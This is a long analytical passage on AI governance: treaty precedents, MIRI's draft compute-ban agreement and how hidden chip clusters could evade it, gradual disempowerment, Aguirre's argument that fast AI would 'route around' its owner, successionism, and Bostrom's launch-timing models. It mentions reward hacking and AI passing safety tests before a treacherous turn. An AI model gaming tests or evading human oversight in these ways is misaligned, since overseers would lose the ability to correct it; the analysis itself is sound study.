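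The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors, so a country could cheat at little risk, and Soviet leaders seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The later ban on chemical weapons included inspections and worked better. Scher and colleagues report that its members declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them.

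An AI treaty without inspections would probably fail in the same way. But training a leading model is easier to detect than making biological weapons, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, while a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. AI research done without those chips is much harder to inspect, more like biological weapons work.

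The attempt to control atomic energy failed before countries had agreed on a treaty. On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its representative Bernard Baruch told a United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. His plan grew out of an American report which, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, relied on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto.

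The main difficulty was that the Soviet Union would have had to admit intrusive inspectors first, in return for what *you need to know about the baruch plan* calls "a pinky promise" that the Americans would give up their own bombs later. The two sides argued until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical plans for control can win wide support when a technology threatens human existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical".

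Rivals negotiating over AI have one advantage over those who negotiated over the atomic bomb in 1946, because nobody has a superintelligence to give up. The United States has a lead, but Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if it paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The governments of 1946 had an advantage too, because they had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city before they began to negotiate over how to control it. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may do no such visible harm before people try to govern them.

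Governments later achieved a good deal with a less ambitious plan, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. It has 191 members and probably kept some countries from building nuclear weapons, though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still did. The world survived those failures, but if nobody could undo the launch of an uncontrolled superintelligence, a treaty against it would have to prevent every launch.

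### Calls not to build

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed, including Russell, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter warned that competition was pushing companies to cut corners on safety. The companies did not pause, and Musk founded a competitor. According to Scher and colleagues, he has indicated that he takes part because he believes someone would build superintelligence even without him.

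Two months later the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The statement did not ask anyone to stop building AI, which presumably made it easier to sign. But their signatures are strong evidence that the companies are not racing merely because their leaders have overlooked the danger.

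A six-month pause is flawed because companies could spend it buying chips and preparing larger models, then train them when it ended. Later proposals replaced the end date with a condition or a limit.

Aguirre (2025) proposed both in *Keep the Future Human*. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, thinks the most acute dangers come from systems that combine high intelligence with generality and the autonomy to act without supervision. He would let people build a self-driving car, which has autonomy but can do only one job, or a program that answers questions on every subject but does not act. He would prohibit systems with all three properties until developers can prove they are controllable.

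To prevent superintelligence, Aguirre would cap the computing power that goes into AI. Training could use no more than 10²⁷ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, which was more than any system had used when he wrote. A running system could perform no more than 10²⁰ FLOP a second. The chips could help enforce these limits. Governments could check where chips are by timing their replies to coded messages. A chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be less than 300 kilometres away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. Governments could also have chips switch off unless their owners regularly renewed a licence.

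Aguirre recognises that such a cap probably would not stop AGI powerful enough to do great harm, so he relies on legal liability for that. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any damage, even if nobody could show that they had been careless, and executives might be personally liable. Developers who could show that a system was weak, narrow or passive would escape these rules. Liability may well deter a company from releasing a product that would injure its customers, but it is much less useful against extinction, because nobody could sue afterwards. Aguirre therefore wants regulators to license the most capable systems before anyone develops them.

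In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. If they are right, no country would gain by building it first, and a country that understood this would stop out of self-interest. But most experts do not share their certainty, and a treaty that depended on it would attract few members.

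The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports the work and most scientists agree that developers can do it "safely and controllably". Bengio signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, and tens of thousands of others. People could sign whether they thought the risk from superintelligence was 5% or 95%. The statement leaves the hardest questions open, including who would decide that scientists agree and how anyone would prevent a secret project.

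The public seems sympathetic. In polling by the institute, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll as confirmation, but the 61% they quote from it is the share of people who think AI poses risks to humanity. Someone can think that about cars or medicines without wanting to ban them. The institute's question is more relevant, though it is easy to agree that a dangerous thing should be safe first. Answers might differ if people had to give up new AI products for twenty years.

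### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a full draft of such a prohibition in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. The two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide only by consensus, and a technical body would do the daily work.

The central rule limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI.

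| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Anyone may do it without permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer must hand over the code and give access to the data beforehand, use only approved techniques, and get written consent from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's and lower than what some developers had already used, such as the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP behind DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

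To enforce these limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors can visit. (Sixteen H100s, which are made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025.) It would also submit a register of the clusters' locations and serial numbers and update it every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips but would need approval to move them, and could destroy them only under supervision. The limit of 16 fits the limits on training, since on optimistic assumptions that many chips would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

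Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the facility where their owners install them. This is easier because TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to print them. Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy the chips or the machines.

Limits on computing power would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to build more capable AI with less of it. The draft therefore prohibits or controls research into better ways of training general AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as discovering drugs. Each country would punish violations at home, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on the restricted subjects and track where they work.

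To detect cheating, inspectors would stay at the declared facilities and monitor them with cameras and power measurements. Both countries would also use satellites and spies, as they already do. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. If there was credible evidence of a hidden site, the Executive Council could call for an inspection, and the country concerned would have to grant access within 24 hours.

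This last rule has a serious flaw. The Council acts by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Inspections matter most in these two countries, so the veto seriously weakens the agreement, even though using it would look suspicious and each country could still rely on its own intelligence-gathering.

Countries would first respond to a violation with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, any member could take "protective actions", ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes on the chips, even against countries that had never joined. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The draft forbids using such an attack to seize territory or change a government. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But the threat is much less credible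 between the United States and China than against a smaller country, because both have nuclear weapons and neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking the sort of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent.

The agreement would last indefinitely. A country could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters, and it would still be subject to attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Members might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had succeeded for years and experts agreed that their methods worked. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. They accept that a five-year agreement might reduce the risk substantially, but want one that can last longer if the problem turns out to be hard.

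### Cheating, better algorithms, power and China

How much a cheat could achieve depends on how many chips it could hide. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000, and that the search becomes quite difficult below 100. They are unsure about 1,000. At the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden H100s could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 12 days. That would break the agreement, but the resulting model would be no more advanced than those already in use in 2025. The same chips would need 32 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Inspectors can therefore miss small sites without disaster, as long as dangerous AI takes a great deal of computing power.

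Better algorithms could erase this margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, it would fall a thousandfold in a little over six years, and the 1,000 hidden chips could do in 12 days what would once have taken them 32 years. Eventually, ordinary computers might be enough. A single discovery could also bring several years of progress at once.

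Scher and colleagues' answer is the ban on research. They call such bans "normally a bad idea", but see no alternative, since better algorithms would otherwise make any limit on chips useless. They also think the ban is enforceable, because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. This is persuasive for large projects, which need many people and would be hard to keep secret, but not for a handful of people with a new idea, who would leave no more trace than the Soviet biologists did. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that small efforts would be difficult to detect.

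The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. By late 2026, however, AI was doing a substantial part of that research. Scher and colleagues had warned that once models could advance the research significantly by themselves, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be much more intrusive. An agreement signed now would therefore probably need stricter inspections than the one they drafted.

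Under the agreement, governments would watch researchers and decide what large computers may do, and two governments would have a veto over AI development everywhere. An authoritarian state could easily abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence, with little to stop them from keeping power permanently. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is far off or impossible, people would have accepted the surveillance for nothing. The safeguards Scher and colleagues suggest, such as openness and narrow legal powers, would also protect people least in the countries where abuse is most likely.

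Many critics think China would benefit most from a halt. After the October 2025 statement, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues quote him as saying that a halt by the United States alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". Scher and colleagues agree that a halt by one country would achieve little, so their draft agreement binds both the United States and China. They accept that the United States would give up its technological lead, but think this loss is smaller than the danger of racing.

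Whether China would sign depends partly on what it wants. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If so, American leaders who race because they assume China is racing may prompt it to start. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly denied that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing makes the other side more likely to race and that winning may be worth less than people suppose. In the terms of the moratorium model, they think C is high enough for each country to copy the other. Alibaba's plans are some evidence against the claim about China, though they are not government policy.

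The most immediate obstacle was that neither the United States nor China wanted such an agreement. Scher and colleagues wrote that as of mid-2025 the two countries were not worried enough to stop, and they proposed reaching an agreement in stages, beginning with measures to build confidence and make AI projects more transparent. Arms control has often progressed this way. But nuclear negotiators could take nine years over a treaty because warheads did not become easier for small groups to build in the meantime. Although a slower approach to AI is easier to agree on, AI chips spread and algorithms improve during the delay, which leaves more for inspectors to find.

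## 2025: losing control to machines that obey

Treaties and race models mostly concern a machine that escapes control and acts against people. In 2025, two works argued that machines could displace people without rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argued that people would lose their influence once nobody needed their work. Aguirre argued that a superintelligence would be too fast and too complicated for its owners to direct, even if it were willing to obey.

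### When nobody needs people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why governments, economies and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that rulers and employers need people to do the work, which gives them an incentive to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content, even where nobody votes. Kulveit and colleagues think this second reason is easy to overlook because it has been present in every society so far.

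Coffee is available to buy because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and people can pay for it because they do useful work themselves. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, pay for labour had made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century. Earlier machines took over single tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people other work to do. AI could take over nearly all mental work, including the new jobs people would otherwise move into. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would then tend to lose to competitors that let AI decide.

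People might not feel poorer at first. If the economy grew a hundredfold while their share of it fell from 100% to 2%, they would be twice as rich but have almost no say in what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". It becomes "absolute" when people struggle to meet basic needs. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, said in an August 2025 interview that this could happen once the machine economy ran short of land or energy and people had to bid against it. If land cost ten times as much, people with twice their old income could buy only a fifth as much.

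The argument is clearest for a state that gets its money from AI companies instead of from taxes on wages. Suppose a government collects $1,000 billion a year, of which $800 billion comes from what people earn and spend. It wants to ban demonstrations, but the ban would set off strikes that cut the $800 billion by a tenth, costing the government $80 billion, or 8% of its revenue. Now suppose that AI does most of the work and the government collects $2,000 billion, of which only $40 billion comes from what people earn and spend and the rest comes equally from ten AI companies. The same strikes would cost it $4 billion, or 0.2% of its revenue, but it would lose $196 billion if one of the companies moved abroad, so it would have far more reason to please that company than the strikers.

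Spending on people changes in the same way. If a university place costs $100,000 and raises a graduate's lifetime taxes by $150,000, even a government that cares nothing for students will provide it. If AI does the graduate's job, the government gets nothing back and will provide the place only out of kindness or because voters insist.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Norway is a counterexample that resembles today's rich democracies. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one despite earning a great deal from oil since the 1970s. But Norway still taxes its people and needs them as workers, police and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what any government can do to its population. Every oil state so far has faced that limit,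 but automated police and surveillance would remove it.

Culture is the least obvious case. Kulveit and colleagues describe ideas as competing to spread from person to person, and point out that an ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them. If AI systems also write, recommend and pass on ideas, such an ideology might survive even after ruining its followers. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting. But people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining, so the example is weak evidence that ideas could spread without people.

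A healthy part of society might not be able to repair the others. If wages disappeared, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state for everything while it depended on them for very little. The companies could also use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, and win rules that made them even richer. Duvenaud adds that people living on a fixed total of state payments could gain only at one another's expense. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing to do but campaign for more, governments would have to restrict protest to survive.

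In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the feedback in this account only makes things worse. In real societies, people organise against changes they dislike, and the expectation of powerful AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mainly to explain why it might fail. The strike example suggests that both sides could be right at different times, because a government can hardly ignore losing 8% of its revenue but can easily ignore losing 0.2%. Resistance is therefore much more likely to work early, but that is also when people may be getting richer and see little to resist.

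### The slow chief executive

In *Control Inversion* (November 2025), Aguirre argues that superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it to its owner. He says people meaningfully control a machine only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down. He argues that a machine with other aims would outwit anyone who tried to do these things, much as Omohundro and Bostrom had feared. He also thinks control would fail even if the machine were perfectly aligned, because of speed, complexity and competition.

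To explain the problem of speed, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company, so that it gets through 50 working days during one of her eight-hour days. If the company needs her approval 100 times in each of its days, and each request takes her five minutes, she can deal with 96 of the 5,000 requests. The other 4,904 have to wait or go ahead without her. She loses control of the company without anyone rebelling, because, as Clark (2025) describes in *Import AI 435*, it develops well-meaning ways to "route around" her so that it can keep working.

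Aguirre gave another example in Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *AI* (2025). You ask a willing assistant that runs a thousand times faster than you to invent a fusion reactor. It could ask whether you want 10 gigawatts or 100, but if you take one minute to answer, that is like nearly 17 hours of waiting for the assistant. After a few such questions, it will probably start guessing.

Speed alone doesn't take power away from the owner, because she can make the machine wait. She could also check only a sample of its decisions. Tax offices audit a small fraction of returns and still get most people to pay. Sampling should work even better with a machine that obeys, because the machine would apply each of her corrections to every similar case.

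However, sampling works only if the decisions she samples are simple enough for her to understand. Aguirre compares a human in control of a superintelligence to "a fern controlling General Motors", and extra time would not help the fern. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit to argue that people can hold a political authority to account only if they can tell when it is interfering with them arbitrarily, which requires cognitive abilities comparable to the authority's.

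The comparison with a fern is exaggerated, because people have goals and can usually tell when they dislike a result. A company's directors can dismiss its chief executive if its aircraft crash, even if they could never design an aircraft themselves. But crashes are easy to see. The machine's owner might find out too late if a plan for the economy took thirty years to go wrong, or if she learned about the results only from the machine's reports. She could have a second AI check the first, but she would then have to trust that one.

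A cautious chief executive could use only the plans she understands and let the machine act only as fast as she can approve its decisions. But her company would then make about one-fiftieth as many decisions as a rival that doesn't wait for approval, so she would be under great pressure to stop requiring it. Developers are also trying hard to make AI more autonomous, and Aguirre calls autonomy and control "almost antithetical" because autonomy means acting without human oversight. The pressure on the chief executive comes from rivals rather than from the machine, however, so a rule that bound all the companies would relieve it.

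Aguirre concludes that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. In the race models of Armstrong and Roussel, a winner whose machine works safely keeps the prize. If Aguirre is right, the winner would not keep it for long, if at all, and a government that understood this would have much less reason to race. He says people might in theory control a superintelligence if they proved mathematically that its design was safe and extended its abilities gradually, but this would require almost completely reversing current priorities. He also thinks people are far closer to building superintelligence than to being able to control it.

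Clark, who works at Anthropic, finds the comparison with a slow chief executive "quite persuasive". He adds that AI systems now show problems that Aguirre and others predicted, such as "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what people wanted. These problems are good evidence for the danger from misaligned machines, but the evidence that people would lose control of obedient ones is still mostly analogy.

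### Rights, advice and delegation

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes, argues against much of Kulveit and colleagues' case. Its first objection is that people would still own everything. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the human owners of capital. If the systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Competition would not force anyone to let AI own property either, because a person can let a machine invest money without supervision and still keep the profits.

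Duvenaud answers that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the wealth it created went to other people. Kings once had absolute power, and many of their successors are figureheads. Legal rights may therefore be worth little to people who no longer produce anything or understand what is happening. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" and that people might collect a small rent forever.

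The aristocrats illustrate relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, since they stayed far richer than most of the population. They could also have bought shares in the new industries, as anyone with savings can do now. The more serious weakness of the objection is that most people own little capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this and expects power to end up with a few owners and officials. It estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is roughly a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Most people might not feel much difference between losing their say to a few dozen humans and losing it to machines.

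Another argument in the notes is that aligned AI would warn people in time. The leaders of the United States, China and a few companies could ask truthful AI advisers where current policies were heading. These leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement, and would have a strong reason to stop a process that was about to remove them from power. Duvenaud replies that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they have before world wars. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI powerful enough to organise an effective protest.

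How well advice works seems to depend on how many people have to act on it. A dozen leaders could probably stop the drift, but they would then hold most of the power themselves. If hundreds of companies and many governments were competing, no small group would be in charge, but agreement would be much harder to reach. Measures against concentrated power can therefore make the drift worse, and vice versa. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a world with many competitors to strengthen the case opposing its own. Customers there prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term risks, and fewer and fewer people insist on truthful AI.

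A third objection is that people have always delegated. Nobody understands everything a modern government does, and few people want to run a central bank. According to the notes, aligned AI might also be less selfish and more competent than human officials, so not handing decisions over could be a grave mistake, and people who insist on deciding for themselves are like a ten-year-old making big decisions. Aguirre uses a similar comparison when he says that parents keep their children safe without being controlled by them.

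But adults living under a superintelligence would not eventually take over from it, as children do from their parents. Human institutions also consist of people who need wages, can refuse orders and have to live under the rules they make. Delegating a decision to an AI system is safest when people can take back control, so a government might reasonably let AI set bus timetables long before it let AI command the police. Kulveit and colleagues suggest compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, progressive taxes on AI revenue and AI delegates to represent each person's interests. They think limits on AI's influence would mostly delay the process, because each limit would mean giving up some benefit, which would tempt people to evade it. They also say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process altogether.

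*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving most of this work until the problem appears, when people will understand it better and have AI to help. Waiting is sensible for problems that stay equally easy to fix, but it is riskier here because people would be losing their power to demand a remedy through strikes, taxes and votes.

### Welcoming a successor

Some people would not regard the replacement of humans by machines as a failure. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that people pass on culture as well as genes, and that machines could carry the culture forward without the genes. He saw these machines as humanity's children, and later wrote that people should give them every advantage and then bow out. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) criticises this tradition as a techno-utopian dream of freeing the mind from the body.

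Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks succession by AI is inevitable. He argues that no authority speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. He encourages people to take pride in AIs as their offspring and, like parents, to try to give them good values without expecting to run their lives.

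The last step in Sutton's argument is the one Turing took in 1951, and it still needs a reason why people could not keep control. The first step describes the present fairly, but people have limited some technologies without a world authority. Aguirre calls the inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate" in *The choice before us*, the final chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. Even if Sutton is right that succession will happen, that wouldn't make it good, just as people still try to postpone death although it has been inevitable too.

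Daniel Faggella, who writes and speaks about the future of AI, would hand control only to a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the course of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. He does not want companies or countries to race to build whatever comes first, so his view supports caution while nobody can tell whether a machine is worthy.

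A commenter in *Alignment and succession*, an online discussion, points out that a person could favour succession without wanting to maximise anything, although critics often say that its supporters want to maximise a single quantity, such as intelligence. For instance, the person might want to replace every human with a copy of an AI model they admire. The commenter compares this to replacing some forests with better ones while keeping others for variety. The main difficulty with the comparison is that people, unlike forests, would have views about being replaced.

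On the person-affecting view, even a splendid machine civilisation could not make up for harm to people alive now. The impersonal view is more favourable to succession, because if possible future beings count, it is hard to see why they must be human. But they would presumably have to be conscious. Bostrom imagined a civilisation that kept growing after consciousness had disappeared from it, and called it a "Disneyland with no children". If there were an even chance that machine successors would be conscious, and their future would be worthless if they weren't, a future with conscious machines would have to be more than twice as valuable as a human one for succession to have the higher expected value.

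Conscious successors might also have values that nobody would admire. Duvenaud thinks competition favours "locust-like" beings that want growth for its own sake, whatever their designers hoped for. He finds it unlikely that the best future requires existing people to die or suffer, and would rather let them flourish and decide later what should follow them. Faggella could agree with much of this, since neither wants a race to determine what succeeds humanity.

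*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such views may spread because they ease the pain of thinking that AI could destroy us, by presenting our replacement as heroic, desirable or inevitable. This may be true of some believers, but a comforting belief can still be correct, so the explanation doesn't refute Moravec's or Faggella's arguments.

Supporters of machine successors have a better reason to hesitate, which is that the decision can wait. People who keep control can still hand it over in a century, when they may know how to tell whether a machine is conscious, but they could not take it back from a successor that turned out not to be. Bostrom's 2003 calculation showed that even an enormous delay would sacrifice little of the long-run future. Someone who cares about that future, and doesn't mind who lives in it, could therefore wait a very long time to be surer that its inhabitants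 would be conscious.

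## 2026: the case for building soon, and the replies

People alive today cannot wait a century for a superintelligence that might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, out by February 2026, Bostrom takes the person-affecting view and works out when people should launch one. His answer is very different from the one in *Astronomical Waste*, where he put safety ahead of speed for the sake of future lives.

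### Now or never

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence at once or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

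(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%.

The limit is that high only if people live very long lives. If superintelligence raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

Bostrom replied to a critic that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable, because the model measures only life expectancy. At that risk, everyone would almost certainly die at once. The average would stay at about 40 years only because of the small chance that everyone would live for more than a thousand.

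### How long to wait

The next model lets people wait while researchers make the machine safer. A person's yearly risk of death is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the launch comes in year t, life expectancy is

(1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) ÷ m₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. The best date satisfies

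−p′(t) = m₀ × (1 − p(t)) − m₁.

The left side is how much another year of safety work lowers the launch risk. The right side is the chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small correction for the year of ordinary life that people gain by waiting. The rule resembles Binder's, but the background hazard is each person's death instead of humanity's extinction.

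The figures in this paragraph are new calculations from the formula and do not come from Bostrom's paper. Suppose again that launch risk starts at 20% and p(t) = 0.2 × e^(−0.1t). The best wait is about three and a half months, when the risk is 19.4%. On the impersonal view, the same curve gave a wait of about 30 years and a risk of just under 1%. In this model, someone who had to wait 30 years would have a 53% chance of dying before launch, and life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 676. If launch risk starts at 50% instead, the best wait is about nine and a half years, when the risk is also 19.4%.

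Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50%, people should wait 1.7 years if the risk falls by 90% a year, because most of it is soon gone. They should wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10% a year. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch immediately, because their risk of dying while they waited would outweigh the gain in safety.

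These short waits depend heavily on the simplifying assumption of a constant death rate of 1/40 a year, at which about 200 million of the eight billion people now alive would die in the next year. By Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the real number is about 62 million, or 0.8%, because most people are young and will die decades from now. The rule for the best date also works with a changing death rate. Using 0.8% lengthens the wait in the 20% example from under four months to about 11 years. Today's population would be older by then and dying at a higher rate, but even a rate of 1% would give a wait of almost nine years.

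A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country is an extreme case because her risk of death is already as low as superintelligence would make it. Launching this year instead of next would therefore not raise her life expectancy. If longer life is all she wants, she should wait for as long as superintelligence is becoming safer to launch, at least until her own risk starts to rise. Bostrom does say that young and healthy people can accept longer delays, but the average person in his model ages so unrealistically that it is hard to tell from the model how many people are in this position.

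### Discounting, better lives and fear of risk

Bostrom then varies his assumptions about what people care about. The table shows how long it is best to wait before launch if safety work lowers the launch risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above.

| What people count | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
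| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life is twice as good after the launch | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People dislike risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

(The first wait is longer than three and a half months because e^(−0.1t) falls by only 9.5% a year. When the best date is so close, a small change in the rate can double it.)

Discounting delays the launch because it shrinks the prize. At 3% a year, a rate many people would find modest, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years now, and the 40 years that people expect without the launch are worth about 18. The prize is therefore less than twice what they have, instead of 35 times as much. This lowers the limit from 97% to 44% in the choice between now and never.

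If life would be better after the launch, the best launch date is earlier, since people lose more by missing it. But with 3% discounting and 10% yearly safety progress, it is best to wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good life would be afterwards, because people with more to gain also have more reason to make sure they get it. If life after the launch would be much better, discounting can favor an earlier launch instead of a later one, because impatient people want that life to begin sooner.

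Accounting for risk aversion again delays the launch. Bostrom says few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He bases his measure of risk aversion on health economics studies, which imply that doubling a person's remaining life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with those preferences would refuse the coin toss but accept a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling their remaining life and a 40% chance of immediate death. Many people would probably refuse that too, so this correction may well be too small.

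Bostrom concludes that, even with these changes, the best delays are still usually modest. This is fair when safety improves quickly. But when it improves by only 1% a year and the starting risk is 50%, the best wait goes from zero to 29 years, back to zero, and then to 4.4 years down the rows of the table. Nobody knows which row describes people best, so the models give little guidance in this case.

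The old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch than others. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore brings the date forward. The view that a life is complete at about seventy would move it back, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that view, citing a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

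### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may progress unevenly. Until AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work. Once developers have a system they could launch, researchers can examine it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" then, with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out.

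This favours a short pause just before the launch. Suppose that AGI arrives with a 20% launch risk, that the first six months of work halve the risk, and that later work lowers it by only 2% a year. At the death rate Bostrom uses, waiting six months exposes each person to about a 1.2% chance of dying and cuts the launch risk by ten percentage points. Waiting another year adds a 2.5% chance of dying and cuts the launch risk by only 0.2 points. In most of his own scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, getting there sooner would often be best, because the windfall would begin earlier.

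Other changes near the launch could lengthen or shorten the pause. Waiting would become more dangerous if weaker AI systems helped people make new biological weapons or start wars, and safer if medicine improved. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, even without AGI. They might then wait 50 years to launch, because about as many people would die in that time as now die in ten years.

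With tests, researchers can follow a rule for when to launch instead of fixing a date. In Bostrom's model, the risk when AGI first exists is one of seven values between 1% and 99%, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has lowered the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. If they could test the system at the outset, one pass would lower their estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. They should launch soon after repeated passes and keep working after failures. But the model does not include machines that would pass every test while waiting for the right moment to make a treacherous turn.

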